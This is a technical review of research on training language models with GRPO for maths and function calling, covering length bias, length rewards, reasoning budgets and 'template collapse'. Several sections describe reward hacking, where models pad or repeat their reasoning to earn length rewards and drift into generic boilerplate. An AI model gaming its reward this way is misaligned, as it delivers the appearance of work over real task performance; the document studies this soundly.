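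Other evidence also suggests that the extra length comes from wrong responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method and found that training on both correct and wrong responses led to longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote much longer wrong responses than correct ones when trained with GRPO's averaging. The length bias may matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning from correct responses alone with learning from wrong ones alone, and the accuracy results followed the same pattern with and without a correction for the bias.

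*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also ties the direction to difficulty. On hard training data most rollouts are wrong, so the division should lengthen responses until the model can solve most of the questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* makes the same link between low accuracy and longer responses. But the number of wrong rollouts doesn't determine the direction by itself, because GRPO's advantages offset it. If one rollout in five is correct, its advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the four wrong ones combined. Hard questions might also lengthen responses simply because longer reasoning works better on them.

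### Whether ToolRL and Tool-N1 divide by length

Qian and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do not divide by response length in their printed objectives. As printed, these objectives would give every token in a rollout with an advantage of +0.86 the same weight at the start of an update, whether the rollout had 50 tokens or 200.

Software does not always match the published formula, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds. All five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not include that step. One of the five was verl, the library that Qian and colleagues used to train ToolRL.

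On the other hand, verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page of the library's documentation, lists a different method as the default, and all of verl's example scripts for GRPO use it. This method, "token-mean", averages over all the tokens in a batch together:

$$\text{original GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{G\,|o_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{token-mean: } \frac{A_i}{\sum_j |o_j|}$$

These are the weights of a single token in rollout $i$, where the token-mean sum is over all rollouts in the batch. Under token-mean, two tokens in the same batch with the same advantage have equal weight, however long their rollouts are.

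The documentation may describe a later version than the one ToolRL used, so we can't be sure which method ToolRL used. The printed formula for Tool-N1 is evidence against the division, but the code may still include it. The figures of 0.0172 and 0.0043 therefore illustrate the original version of GRPO, but haven't been shown to explain the length changes in either model.

### Groups in which every rollout earns the same reward

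When all the rollouts for a request earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens when every call is correct or every call is wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards is then zero, so Qian and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero.

Such groups become common as a model improves. If it gets a request right 90 percent of the time and its rollouts are independent, all four rollouts in a group will be correct about 66 percent of the time. At 97 percent accuracy, this rises to 89 percent. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses to each of 256 maths questions from Qwen3-8B and split them into groups of five. Even before training, about 42 percent of those groups had a uniform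 reward.

The model's reasoning for a request can change even when all of that request's rollouts earn the same reward. Updates from other requests alter the same weights, so how the model reasons about an easy request may come to depend on what works for harder ones. Other terms in the objective, such as the penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, can also change the reasoning.

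Groups that are almost uniform instead give the rare outcome a large weight. If three of four calls are correct under the all-or-nothing reward, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Liu, Chen and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Late in training, the few remaining failures could therefore have a large influence on the reasoning. The model will learn to write less if those failures happen to be wordy, and more if they happen to be terse.

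### A case where training favoured more thinking

Zhu and colleagues studied the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which have a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode. In no-thinking mode, the prompt ends with an empty pair of think tags, and the model goes straight to its response. They trained the models in this mode with GRPO on maths problems, using a reward that depended only on the final answer.

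The responses grew longer at every model size. On 90 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. Words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Zhu and colleagues used token-mean averaging, so GRPO's division by each response's length can't have caused the growth in length.

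They then tested whether the advantages themselves favoured text that resembled the thinking mode. They scored each response by how much more probability the original model assigned to its text after a thinking-mode prompt than after a no-thinking prompt. Correct responses scored higher than wrong ones in the groups with one, two, three and four correct answers, but the gap was small. Correct responses were between 1.6 and 5.9 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to outscore a randomly chosen response.

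Zhu and colleagues tested whether such a small difference could affect the model by taking a single gradient step from the original Qwen3-8B under several weightings of the responses. They measured how far the model's internal activations moved towards those of the thinking mode, on a scale where 0 is the original no-thinking mode and 1 is a shift as large as the full difference between the modes. Full training moved the 8B model by 0.56.

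| Weighting of the responses | Movement after one step |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| Every response weighted equally | +0.0006 |

The most informative condition is the shuffled one, which uses the same responses and advantages but breaks the link between a response's advantage and whether its answer was correct. Without that link, the movement towards the thinking mode reversed slightly. This is good experimental evidence that a reward for the answer alone can change how a model reasons, by reinforcing whatever text accompanies correct answers. However, the experiment covers only the first step of training, and it measures activations because a single step changes the text too little to detect reliably.

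A more visible side effect appeared when Zhu and colleagues tripled the total change that training had made to the 8B model's weights. The resulting model wrote a closing think tag in 51 percent of its responses, usually near the end, where the thinking mode would put it. The original model never wrote the tag in 1,260 no-thinking responses. The prompt had already closed the empty think block, and the reward didn't depend on the tag.

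Training seems to have revived a way of reasoning that the model already had. Zhu and colleagues took the small part of the trained 8B model's activations that best separates the two modes and replaced it with the original model's values. This removed 75 percent of the accuracy gain and shortened responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Replacing a control part of the same size removed only 22 percent of the gain. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the rollouts, and a model with a thinking mode probably writes more reflective text in them than a model without one.

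### Why the direction can differ between tasks

The rewards for the research-idea model and the maths models ignored their reasoning but had opposite effects on its length. Longer thinking was associated with failure in the research-idea model, while text that resembled longer thinking was associated with success in the maths models. We can't predict from either result whether a function-calling model's reasoning will get longer or shorter, because that depends on which of its own rollouts are correct.

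This could also be why the length of the reasoning seems to depend on how much the model has to work out. For many single-turn calls, the model only has to copy the argument values from the request. Extra reasoning can't improve such a call much, but it can introduce a mistake, so short rollouts may be correct slightly more often.

This would explain why reasoning before single-turn calls tends to shrink, but it is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring, during training with a call reward, how often short and long rollouts for the same request are correct, and whether the change in length disappears when the advantages are shuffled within each group.

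## What happens when longer reasoning is rewarded

In ToolRL, Qian and colleagues rewarded models for writing longer reasoning, which could offset any tendency of a call reward to shorten the reasoning before single-turn calls. The reasoning got longer, but BFCL accuracy fell for both Qwen models they tested and hardly changed for Llama.

### ToolRL's fixed and growing targets

The simpler version adds one term to ToolRL's call reward:

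$$R_{\text{length}} = \min\left(\frac{L}{512},\ 1\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text between the think tags. Qian and colleagues don't state the unit, so the calculations below assume tokens. They chose 512 because the released model rarely wrote responses more than half that long. The new term doesn't depend on the call or on the content of the reasoning, so any 512 tokens earn the full point. The term raises the highest possible reward from 4 to 5.

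This reward converged quickly, so they also tried a target that grows during training:

$$R_{\text{growing}} = \min\left(\frac{L}{512\,(1+p)},\ 1\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of training completed, so the target doubles from 512 to 1,024 over training. But the GRPO settings cap the whole response, including the call, at 1,024 tokens. By the end of training, a model could not earn the full reward for length and still have room to write a call.

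Both versions used the same 4,000 requests as ToolRL's main runs and went through them 15 times. The table gives BFCL accuracy in percent.

| Model | Length reward | Overall | Non-live calls | Live items | Irrelevance items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 46.20 | 77.96 | 60.73 | 56.44 |
| | Fixed | 33.23 | 70.58 | 35.63 | 4.52 |
| | Growing | 28.51 | 53.23 | 38.07 | 25.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 52.98 | 81.58 | 73.78 | 84.85 |
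| | Fixed | 48.89 | 77.83 | 63.56 | 71.22 |
| | Growing | 48.24 | 77.60 | 63.22 | 68.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 44.10 | 74.38 | 56.86 | 62.23 |
| | Fixed | 44.98 | 78.02 | 56.55 | 63.76 |
| | Growing | 43.15 | 75.50 | 56.06 | 57.82 |

The most striking result came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 4.52 percent on irrelevance items with the fixed length reward. It almost never declined to make a call when no tool fitted the request.

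Long reasoning may not have caused the unnecessary calls, because the same model also did very badly on irrelevance items after reward changes that had nothing to do with length. Its score was 12 percent when Qian and colleagues scored the calls as all right or all wrong, 16 percent when they gave format and correctness equal maximum rewards, and 11 percent when they changed the reward weights abruptly during training. The training data didn't explicitly include irrelevance items, which may be why the model's ability to handle them was so fragile.

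The non-live calls are better evidence against the length reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 76 and 79 percent on these calls with the six other reward changes that Qian and colleagues tested, but 71 percent with the fixed length reward and 53 percent with the growing one. Both length rewards also gave Qwen2.5-3B lower overall accuracy than any of the other six changes.

Qian and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so their results don't show how much of this is noise. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reran the ToolRL recipe five times without a length reward and averaged 30.2 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 39.2 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. These averages are 16 and 14 points below the original scores, although the two teams' overall scores for the untrained models differ by less than two points. The 16-point gap for the 1.5B model is larger than the 13-point drop that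 the fixed length reward appears to have caused in that model.

So the size of the drop is very uncertain. Its direction is more believable, because accuracy fell in all four Qwen runs with a length reward. Llama's accuracy changed by about a point or less in either direction, which is no evidence of an effect.

### How much reward padding earns

In a call with two arguments, such as the currency conversion, ToolRL's correctness score gives 1.5 points for each correct argument value. Growing the reasoning from 128 to 512 tokens earns

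$$\frac{512-128}{512} = 0.75$$

This is half the reward for correcting the currency from "euros" to "EUR", and the model can earn it without working anything out. The table shows the effect on four rollouts with the right format, two with the correct call and two with the wrong currency code.

| Currency in the call | Reasoning tokens | Call reward | Advantage | Reward with length | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
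| "EUR" | 512 | 4 | +1 | 5 | +1.34 |
| "EUR" | 128 | 4 | +1 | 4.25 | +0.45 |
| "euros" | 512 | 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.45 |
| "euros" | 128 | 2.5 | −1 | 2.75 | −1.34 |

The correct calls still do better than the wrong ones, but rewarding length cuts both the brief correct rollout's reinforcement and the padded wrong rollout's penalty by more than half.

Padding the reasoning pays off relatively more in calls with more arguments, because the correctness score always runs from −3 to 3 and each argument value makes up a smaller share of it. In a single call with six arguments, one value is worth 0.75 points. A 512-token rollout with one wrong value then earns 4.25, the same as a fully correct rollout with 128 tokens.

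The effect is strongest when every call in a group is correct. With the call reward alone, the model would learn nothing from such a group, but with a length reward, the advantages depend only on length. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, small differences in length can produce advantages as large as big differences do. Four correct rollouts with 100, 110, 120 and 130 tokens of reasoning get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens would give the same advantages.

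These groups become more common as the model improves, so later in training a growing share of the updates would simply favour longer text. Updates also favour longer text when all four rollouts in a group make the same mistake. The fixed reward stops having this effect once every rollout passes 512 tokens, while the growing target keeps rising.

The arithmetic shows that padding earns reward. This incentive may have caused the fall in accuracy, but Qian and colleagues did not test that. They suggest that longer reasoning adds unnecessary complexity and leads the model to overthink. Both could be true, since a model might first learn to write filler and then be confused by it. But the incentive can't be the whole explanation, because Llama had the same incentive and its results differed. Part of the difference may be that, under the fixed reward, the length increase was clearest in the Qwen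 models.

### Padding in maths, and a possible fix

Qian and colleagues don't report whether the extra text repeated itself or contained new reasoning. There is better evidence from maths. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned long reasoning through SFT. When they gave longer correct responses a higher reward, response length grew very rapidly.

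Yeo and colleagues usually rewarded short correct answers more than long ones. They penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, to encourage more thought on hard questions. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on these questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They reduced the problem by penalizing repeated word sequences. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploit rewards for longer responses.

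But a length reward doesn't always produce lasting repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on maths with a reward for format and length that didn't depend on whether the answer was correct. Repetition was high at first but fell sharply after about 15 training steps and stayed low, and the model got better at maths. Perhaps extra tokens are more useful for solving a maths problem than for copying "250" into an argument.

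One possible fix is to reward length only when the call is correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a similar condition in maths, with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn than the correctness reward. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness temporarily fell. With the 7B version, reducing the length reward's weight to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

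Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, at least on the hardest problems. With GRPO, accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, although it fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. With the team's own algorithm, which normalises each reward separately, AIME accuracy rose more, from 53.1 to 57.7 percent.

In function calling, rewarding length only when the call is correct would remove the reward for padding a wrong call. But when every call in a group is correct, length would still determine all the advantages. Yeo and colleagues saw explosive growth in length with a reward for longer correct answers, so this condition alone probably wouldn't prevent padding.

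### Varying the length without training

ToolRL's results can't separate the effect of longer text from that of training on a different reward. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) varied only the text. It used 200 tasks from the part of BFCL where the model chooses among two to four functions and makes one call. The prompt told the model to think step by step within a fixed number of tokens, and generation stopped at that limit. A fixed sentence then prompted the call. With a limit of zero, the model wrote the call immediately.

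| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with 32 tokens of reasoning. With 256, both Qwen models did much worse than with no reasoning, while Phi-3-mini still did much better than with none. These differences are too large to be chance. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 95 percent confidence interval is 57.5 to 70.5 percent at 32 tokens and 19 to 31 percent at 256.

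The Qwen models may need fewer than 32 tokens of reasoning. With 16 tokens, the 1.5B model scored 71.5 percent and the 7B model 84.5 percent. Reasoning can also spoil a call that the model would otherwise get right. For the 1.5B model, 32 tokens of reasoning corrected 60 of the 200 calls and spoiled 20.

Qi sorted the 1.5B model's errors by type, as a percentage of all tasks:

| Budget | Correct | Invented function | Wrong function from the list | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable call |
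|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

Brief reasoning almost eliminated cases where the model chose the wrong function from the list. Argument errors rose from 19.5 to 32 percent of tasks, although the paper's text describes them as falling. Much of that rise occurred because the model chose the right function more often, which gave it more chances to get the arguments wrong. When it chose the right function, it also got the arguments right 69 percent of the time with no reasoning, 67 percent with 32 tokens and 48 percent with 256 tokens. Brief reasoning therefore helped the model choose a function but apparently not fill in the arguments, and long reasoning went with worse results on both.

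### Why the long budgets did so badly

Qi concludes that long reasoning steers the model towards the wrong function. Another result in the same paper makes this hard to accept. The 1.5B model reasoned for 256 tokens as before, but a program then picked whichever listed function the model gave the highest probability, and the model filled in the arguments. The program never picked a wrong function, and accuracy rose from 25 to 58 percent.

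If the reasoning had steered the model towards another function on the list, that function should sometimes have had the highest probability. The model could apparently still identify the right function after 256 tokens, but often failed to name it when writing the call freely.

Filler may be a better explanation for the drop in accuracy. On all 200 tasks, both Qwen models filled whatever token budget they were given. Qi takes this to mean that the larger budgets didn't push them past a natural stopping point. But a model that had finished reasoning and drifted into unrelated text would fill the budget too. In one example, the 1.5B model picked the right weather function after 32 tokens, but after 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which wasn't one of the available functions. Phi-3-mini stopped early on 68 percent of tasks at the 256-token budget, and its accuracy fell much less.

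Qi ruled out one simpler cause, that the format instructions lose their effect by the time the model writes the call. When the format was restated just before the call, accuracy on 100 tasks still fell from 75 percent with 32 tokens of reasoning to 15 percent with 256. If filler causes the drop, these results are good evidence that filler can ruin a call, but weak evidence about long reasoning that stays on the subject.

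Limiting a model's reasoning or inserting text into it doesn't reproduce the effect of a length reward. A hard limit can cut the reasoning off mid-sentence, while a model trained with a length reward can adapt to writing more. Inserting text can also harm performance. *D-CORE* (2026) reports that inserting chosen reasoning patterns between the think tags reduced tool-calling accuracy almost to zero.

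### Naming the function first

Since brief reasoning mainly helped with the choice of function, Qi tried a template that makes the model name a function first, by ending the prompt with "Function:". The model then lists the key arguments and writes the call. For the currency request, the reasoning would be little more than "Function: convert_from_usd" and "Key args: amount=250, currency=EUR". The template allows at most 30 tokens.

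With this template, the 1.5B model scored 64.0 percent and the 7B model 83.0 percent, practically the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. The 1.5B model still did better with 16 tokens of free reasoning. The template's clearest benefit is that neither model's final calls contained an invented function. Qi calls this a structural guarantee, which is too strong, because the template doesn't restrict the model to names on the list. The name after "Function:" was invalid in 0.5 percent of tasks for the 1.5B model and 1.5 percent for the 7B model.

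Qi also compared the template with 32 tokens of free reasoning followed by a forced choice of function name. The 1.5B model did about equally well with either method, but the 7B model scored only 63.5 percent with the forced name, 19.5 points below its score with the template. All of its failures with the forced name were in the arguments. It had scored 82.5 percent with free reasoning and no forced name, so the gap mostly reflects the harm from forcing the name and is weak evidence about whether naming the function first improves the model's reasoning.

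### When longer reasoning might still help

None of the models in these two experiments had special training in long reasoning, and the largest had 7 billion parameters. *ThinkBrake* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which did have such training, by stopping its reasoning at every sentence boundary and asking for the call. Choosing the best stopping point for each task reduced the error rate on an early version of BFCL to 5 percent and the number of thinking tokens by 89 percent. These results exaggerate what early stopping could achieve, because the stopping points were chosen with hindsight and the model had many chances to be right. Still, much of the reasoning was evidently unnecessary for these calls.

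Reasoning can also help a model decline to make a call, although ToolRL's 4.52 percent might suggest otherwise. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026), turning on thinking mode reduced the rate of mistaken calls from 47 to 31 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 51 to 29 percent for Qwen3-14B. In *CacheRL* (2026), removing thinking mode cut the model's validation reward on multi-turn tasks from 0.779 to 0.412. Both studies compare thinking with not thinking, so they don't show how much thinking is best.

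Longer reasoning has accompanied better calls when the reward targeted something other than length. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) included the entropy of the reasoning in the advantage calculation. Entropy here measures how varied the model's word choices are. Qwen3-4B then wrote longer responses than with plain GRPO, and the method scored higher on function calling. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded the content of the reasoning, they also found longer reasoning and higher accuracy.

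Where the extra tokens go may matter as much as how many there are. Hu and colleagues' model did better after SFT on the examples with the most reasoning per call. When they instead chose the examples with the most reasoning in total, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 4.6 points lower than with per-call selection, and slightly lower than with all the data. An example can have a high total because it contains many calls, each with hardly any explanation. Part of the advantage of per-call selection came from the mix of examples, since a random selection with a similar mix scored within 1.4 points of it.

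## How reasoning turns into reusable templates

For the currency request, "Amount 250, code EUR" is concise reasoning, while "I will read the request carefully and call the tool that fits it best" is boilerplate that could come before almost any call.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) use the term template collapse for a state in which a model's reasoning may vary in wording but hardly depends on the request. They found it in models trained on puzzles and other tasks outside ordinary function calling. It may also happen when a model is rewarded for correct function calls, but the evidence is indirect.

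### Variety within a request and across requests

Wang and colleagues split the variety in a model's reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is the model's full input when it starts to reason, including the request and any earlier turns, and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the reasoning across all inputs and measures how varied it is. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the reasoning when the input is known, and measures how much the reasoning varies between rollouts for the same input. The difference, $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, or input dependence.

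In the earlier case of eight equally likely requests, reasoning that always identifies the right one carries 3 bits of information about the request. If the model also has four equally likely ways of phrasing its reasoning for each request, the variety within each request adds 2 bits, for a total of 5. If the model instead picks at random from the same 32 equally likely stock sentences for every request, the total is still 5 bits, but the input dependence is zero. Someone who monitored only the variety within each request would see it rise from 2 to 5 bits and might think the reasoning had improved.

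The two quantities give four possible states:

| | Depends on the request | Hardly depends on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording varies between rollouts | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Wording is nearly fixed | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

A model that always writes "Amount 250, code EUR" for this request, and equally specific text for others, has compressed reasoning. A model that fills in "Function:" and "Key args:" before every call also has compressed reasoning, because the labels repeat but their contents change with the request. Repeated phrases therefore aren't enough to show that reasoning has collapsed. A model that writes "I will call the tool" every time is in low-entropy collapse, which is easier to notice than template collapse because the entropy falls too.

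### Matching each text to its request

Mutual information can't be computed exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of requests and the reasoning the model wrote for each, then compute the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning after every request in the batch. Specific reasoning should be most probable after its own request, while boilerplate should be about equally probable after any of them.

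This small example uses invented numbers. The three middle columns show base-2 logarithms of the probabilities, so a text at −12 is twice as probable as one at −13.

| Reasoning | After "250 dollars in euros?" | After "90 dollars in yen?" | After "Weather in Oslo?" | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the euro request: "The user has 250 dollars and wants euros, so the code is EUR." | −20 | −40 | −60 | 1.58 |
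| For the yen request: "The user wants to convert dollars into another currency." | −13 | −12 | −30 | 1.00 |
| For the Oslo request: "I will call the tool that fits the request." | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The score compares the text's probability after its own request with its average probability over the batch:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p(Z \mid X_{\text{own}}) - \log_2\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} p(Z \mid X_j)\Big)$$

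The first text is so improbable after the other two requests that its average probability is almost exactly a third of $2^{-20}$. Its score is therefore $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, the maximum for three requests. The second text rules out the weather request but is only slightly more probable after the yen request than after the euro request. The third carries no information about the request. The average score, 0.86 bits, is the estimate of input dependence.

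A simpler measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that are more probable after their own request than after any other request in the batch. The first two texts meet this criterion, while the third is tied across three requests. If the reasoning were completely generic, retrieval accuracy would fall to chance, which is 12.5 percent for a batch of eight requests and 1.6 percent for a batch of 64.

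Several of the measures in *RAGEN-2* also divide by the length of the text. The first text above can't score more than 1.58 bits at any length, so doubling its length would halve its score per token. Dividing by length penalises filler, but also useful reasoning that comes after the request is identifiable.

The test is also easy to pass when the requests are very different. Reasoning that just repeats the word "Oslo" would match the weather request perfectly without working anything out. So while a low score is good evidence of boilerplate, a high score is only weak evidence of good reasoning.

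### Input dependence fell before success did

Wang and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5-3B, using PPO, GRPO and two related algorithms, for up to 400 updates. In Sokoban, one of their main tasks, the model pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole. Other tasks were maths questions, the Countdown numbers game, web search, online shopping and programming. Like a reward for correct function calls, these rewards depended on the model's actions or answers and on the output format, not on the content of its reasoning.

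During ordinary training, retrieval accuracy fell early, well before the success rate did. The entropy of the reasoning spiked and stayed high, so it didn't show that the reasoning was becoming generic. Format checks didn't help either, because some runs had almost perfectly formatted outputs but reasoning that depended little on the input.

Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of mutual information had a moderate rank correlation with task success (+0.39). The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Part of the +0.39 correlation may come from the filtering method described below, which many of these runs used at different strengths and which tends to raise both mutual information and task success.

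Some runs don't fit the pattern at all. The table shows results from four Sokoban runs, each using a different rule to choose which requests to learn from.

| Requests used for each update | Highest success rate | Retrieval accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Those that account for 90% of the reward variance | 38% | 84% |
| Those with at least a fifth of the largest reward variance | 45% | 36% |
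| Those selected by length | 16% | 91% |

The run with the highest success rate had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and vice versa. Input dependence may be a useful warning sign, but given these results, it is a poor measure of how well the reasoning works.

Shorter outputs are weak evidence of template collapse, because a model that learns to be concise would also produce them. Wang and colleagues report that outputs got shorter in eight environments, and they treat this as a visible sign of collapse. But two of the eight curves are for Sokoban, one with their filtering method and one without, and outputs shortened in both runs. In their other Sokoban experiments, the same kind of filtering kept input dependence much higher.

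### Does regularization make the reasoning generic?

To explain why reasoning turns into templates, *RAGEN-2* first splits a training update into two parts. The task part comes from the rewards. The regularization part comes from terms that don't depend on the rewards, which here are a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model (the KL penalty) and a bonus for high entropy.

When the rollouts for a request all earn similar rewards, the task part has little to work with. For advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation, its size has an upper limit:

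$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \leq \sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Z \mid x)\rVert^2}$$

$\text{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for request $x$, and the other factor depends on how sensitive the text's probability is to the model's weights. When the variance is close to zero, the task part of the update is too, but the regularization is unchanged. According to Wang and colleagues, regularization then dominates the update and gradually erases the differences between requests.

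They tested the first half of this explanation by sorting requests into six equal groups by reward variance. The task part of the gradient grew steadily with the variance, while the regularization part stayed about the same. This confirms that regularization makes up a larger share of the update when rewards barely differ, but it doesn't show that this larger share makes the reasoning generic.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied which Sokoban requests the model learned from. At each step, they sorted the requests by reward variance and used only one quarter of them. They trained four models this way, one for each quarter.

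| Requests used for training | Success rate | Input-dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that learning from requests with varied rewards keeps the reasoning more specific. The paper describes success as falling steadily from top to bottom, although the last two rows have practically equal success and nearly the same reward variance. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of regularization, because the model also learns less about the task from requests with nearly equal rewards.

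The second half of the explanation is harder to accept, because a KL penalty pulls the reasoning for each request towards what the earlier model would have written for that request. If the earlier model's reasoning was specific, the penalty should help to keep it specific. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that if a model is close enough to the earlier one, its reasoning must depend on the input to a similar degree.

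The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. It encourages varied wording for each request, which raises $H(Z \mid X)$, and input dependence falls unless $H(Z)$ rises by as much. But the training curves in another appendix don't fit this explanation, because input dependence fell sharply in the baseline run and stayed stable in the runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a remedy. A more direct test would be to remove both terms and check whether the reasoning still becomes generic.

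A simpler possible explanation doesn't involve regularization. "I will call the tool" can come before a correct call for any request, so training can reinforce it on all of them, while a sentence about converting 250 dollars to euros fits only one request. If the specific sentence doesn't make a correct call more likely, the generic one could spread because the model can use it more often. None of the experiments tested this.

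### Learning only from requests with varied rewards

To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues filter the requests before each update. They rank the requests by reward variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90 percent. Suppose eight requests have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The total is 10, and the first three add up to 9, so the model trains on only those three. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept 3.2 of 8 requests on average.

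The table gives the highest success rates for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent.

| Task | PPO | PPO with filter | GRPO | GRPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| Maths questions | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Countdown | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

Filtering helped most on Sokoban, though the size of the gain is uncertain because other experiments in the paper with the same model, task and 90 percent setting gave success rates of 24 and 38 percent. The maths and Countdown scores were already too high to improve much.

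With GRPO, filtering lowered the FrozenLake score by 3 points, and by 5 points in a separate run with more requests per batch. The requests in that run had similar reward variances, so Wang and colleagues argue that the filter discarded them more or less at random. Filtering also stopped helping PPO on FrozenLake when the ice made at least 80 percent of the moves random, which left the rewards mostly dependent on luck.

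They also tried keeping every request but training the model only on each request's highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts. On Sokoban, success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while the input-dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A model can evidently get better at a task while its reasoning becomes much more generic.

### Does this carry over to function calls?

Function calling produces many groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single-turn calls, with eight rollouts per request and an all-or-nothing reward. They had already removed requests that seemed too easy or too hard, yet only about 20 percent of the remaining requests produced rewards that differed between rollouts. They saw the same pattern early in the training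 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

But regularization can't make the reasoning generic if the training doesn't include any. Liu and colleagues removed both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Qian and colleagues train ToolRL without a KL penalty, and their printed objective has no entropy bonus either. Without these terms, a group with uniform rewards contributes nothing to the update. The explanation could still apply to Tool-N1, which has a small KL penalty.

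Another difficulty is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can keep the task part from shrinking along with the reward variance. Wang and colleagues reply that this division amplifies noise in groups with low reward variance, but their mathematical result depends on random variation in the reward itself. In ToolRL and Tool-N1, a program compares each call with a reference answer and always gives the same call the same score, so the result's lower limit on the noise is zero.

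If training with ToolRL's reward makes the reasoning generic, regularization can't be the cause. One possible cause is the spread of reusable sentences, which requires only that generic and specific reasoning lead to correct calls about equally often.

The tasks are also very different. Every Sokoban request poses the same kind of puzzle with a different layout, while function-calling requests differ in their tools, names and amounts. The model has to put many of these details into the call, which might make it more likely to mention them in its reasoning. This is a guess, but the matching test could check it. The requests in a batch should share a tool, because otherwise the tool's name might be enough to identify the right request.

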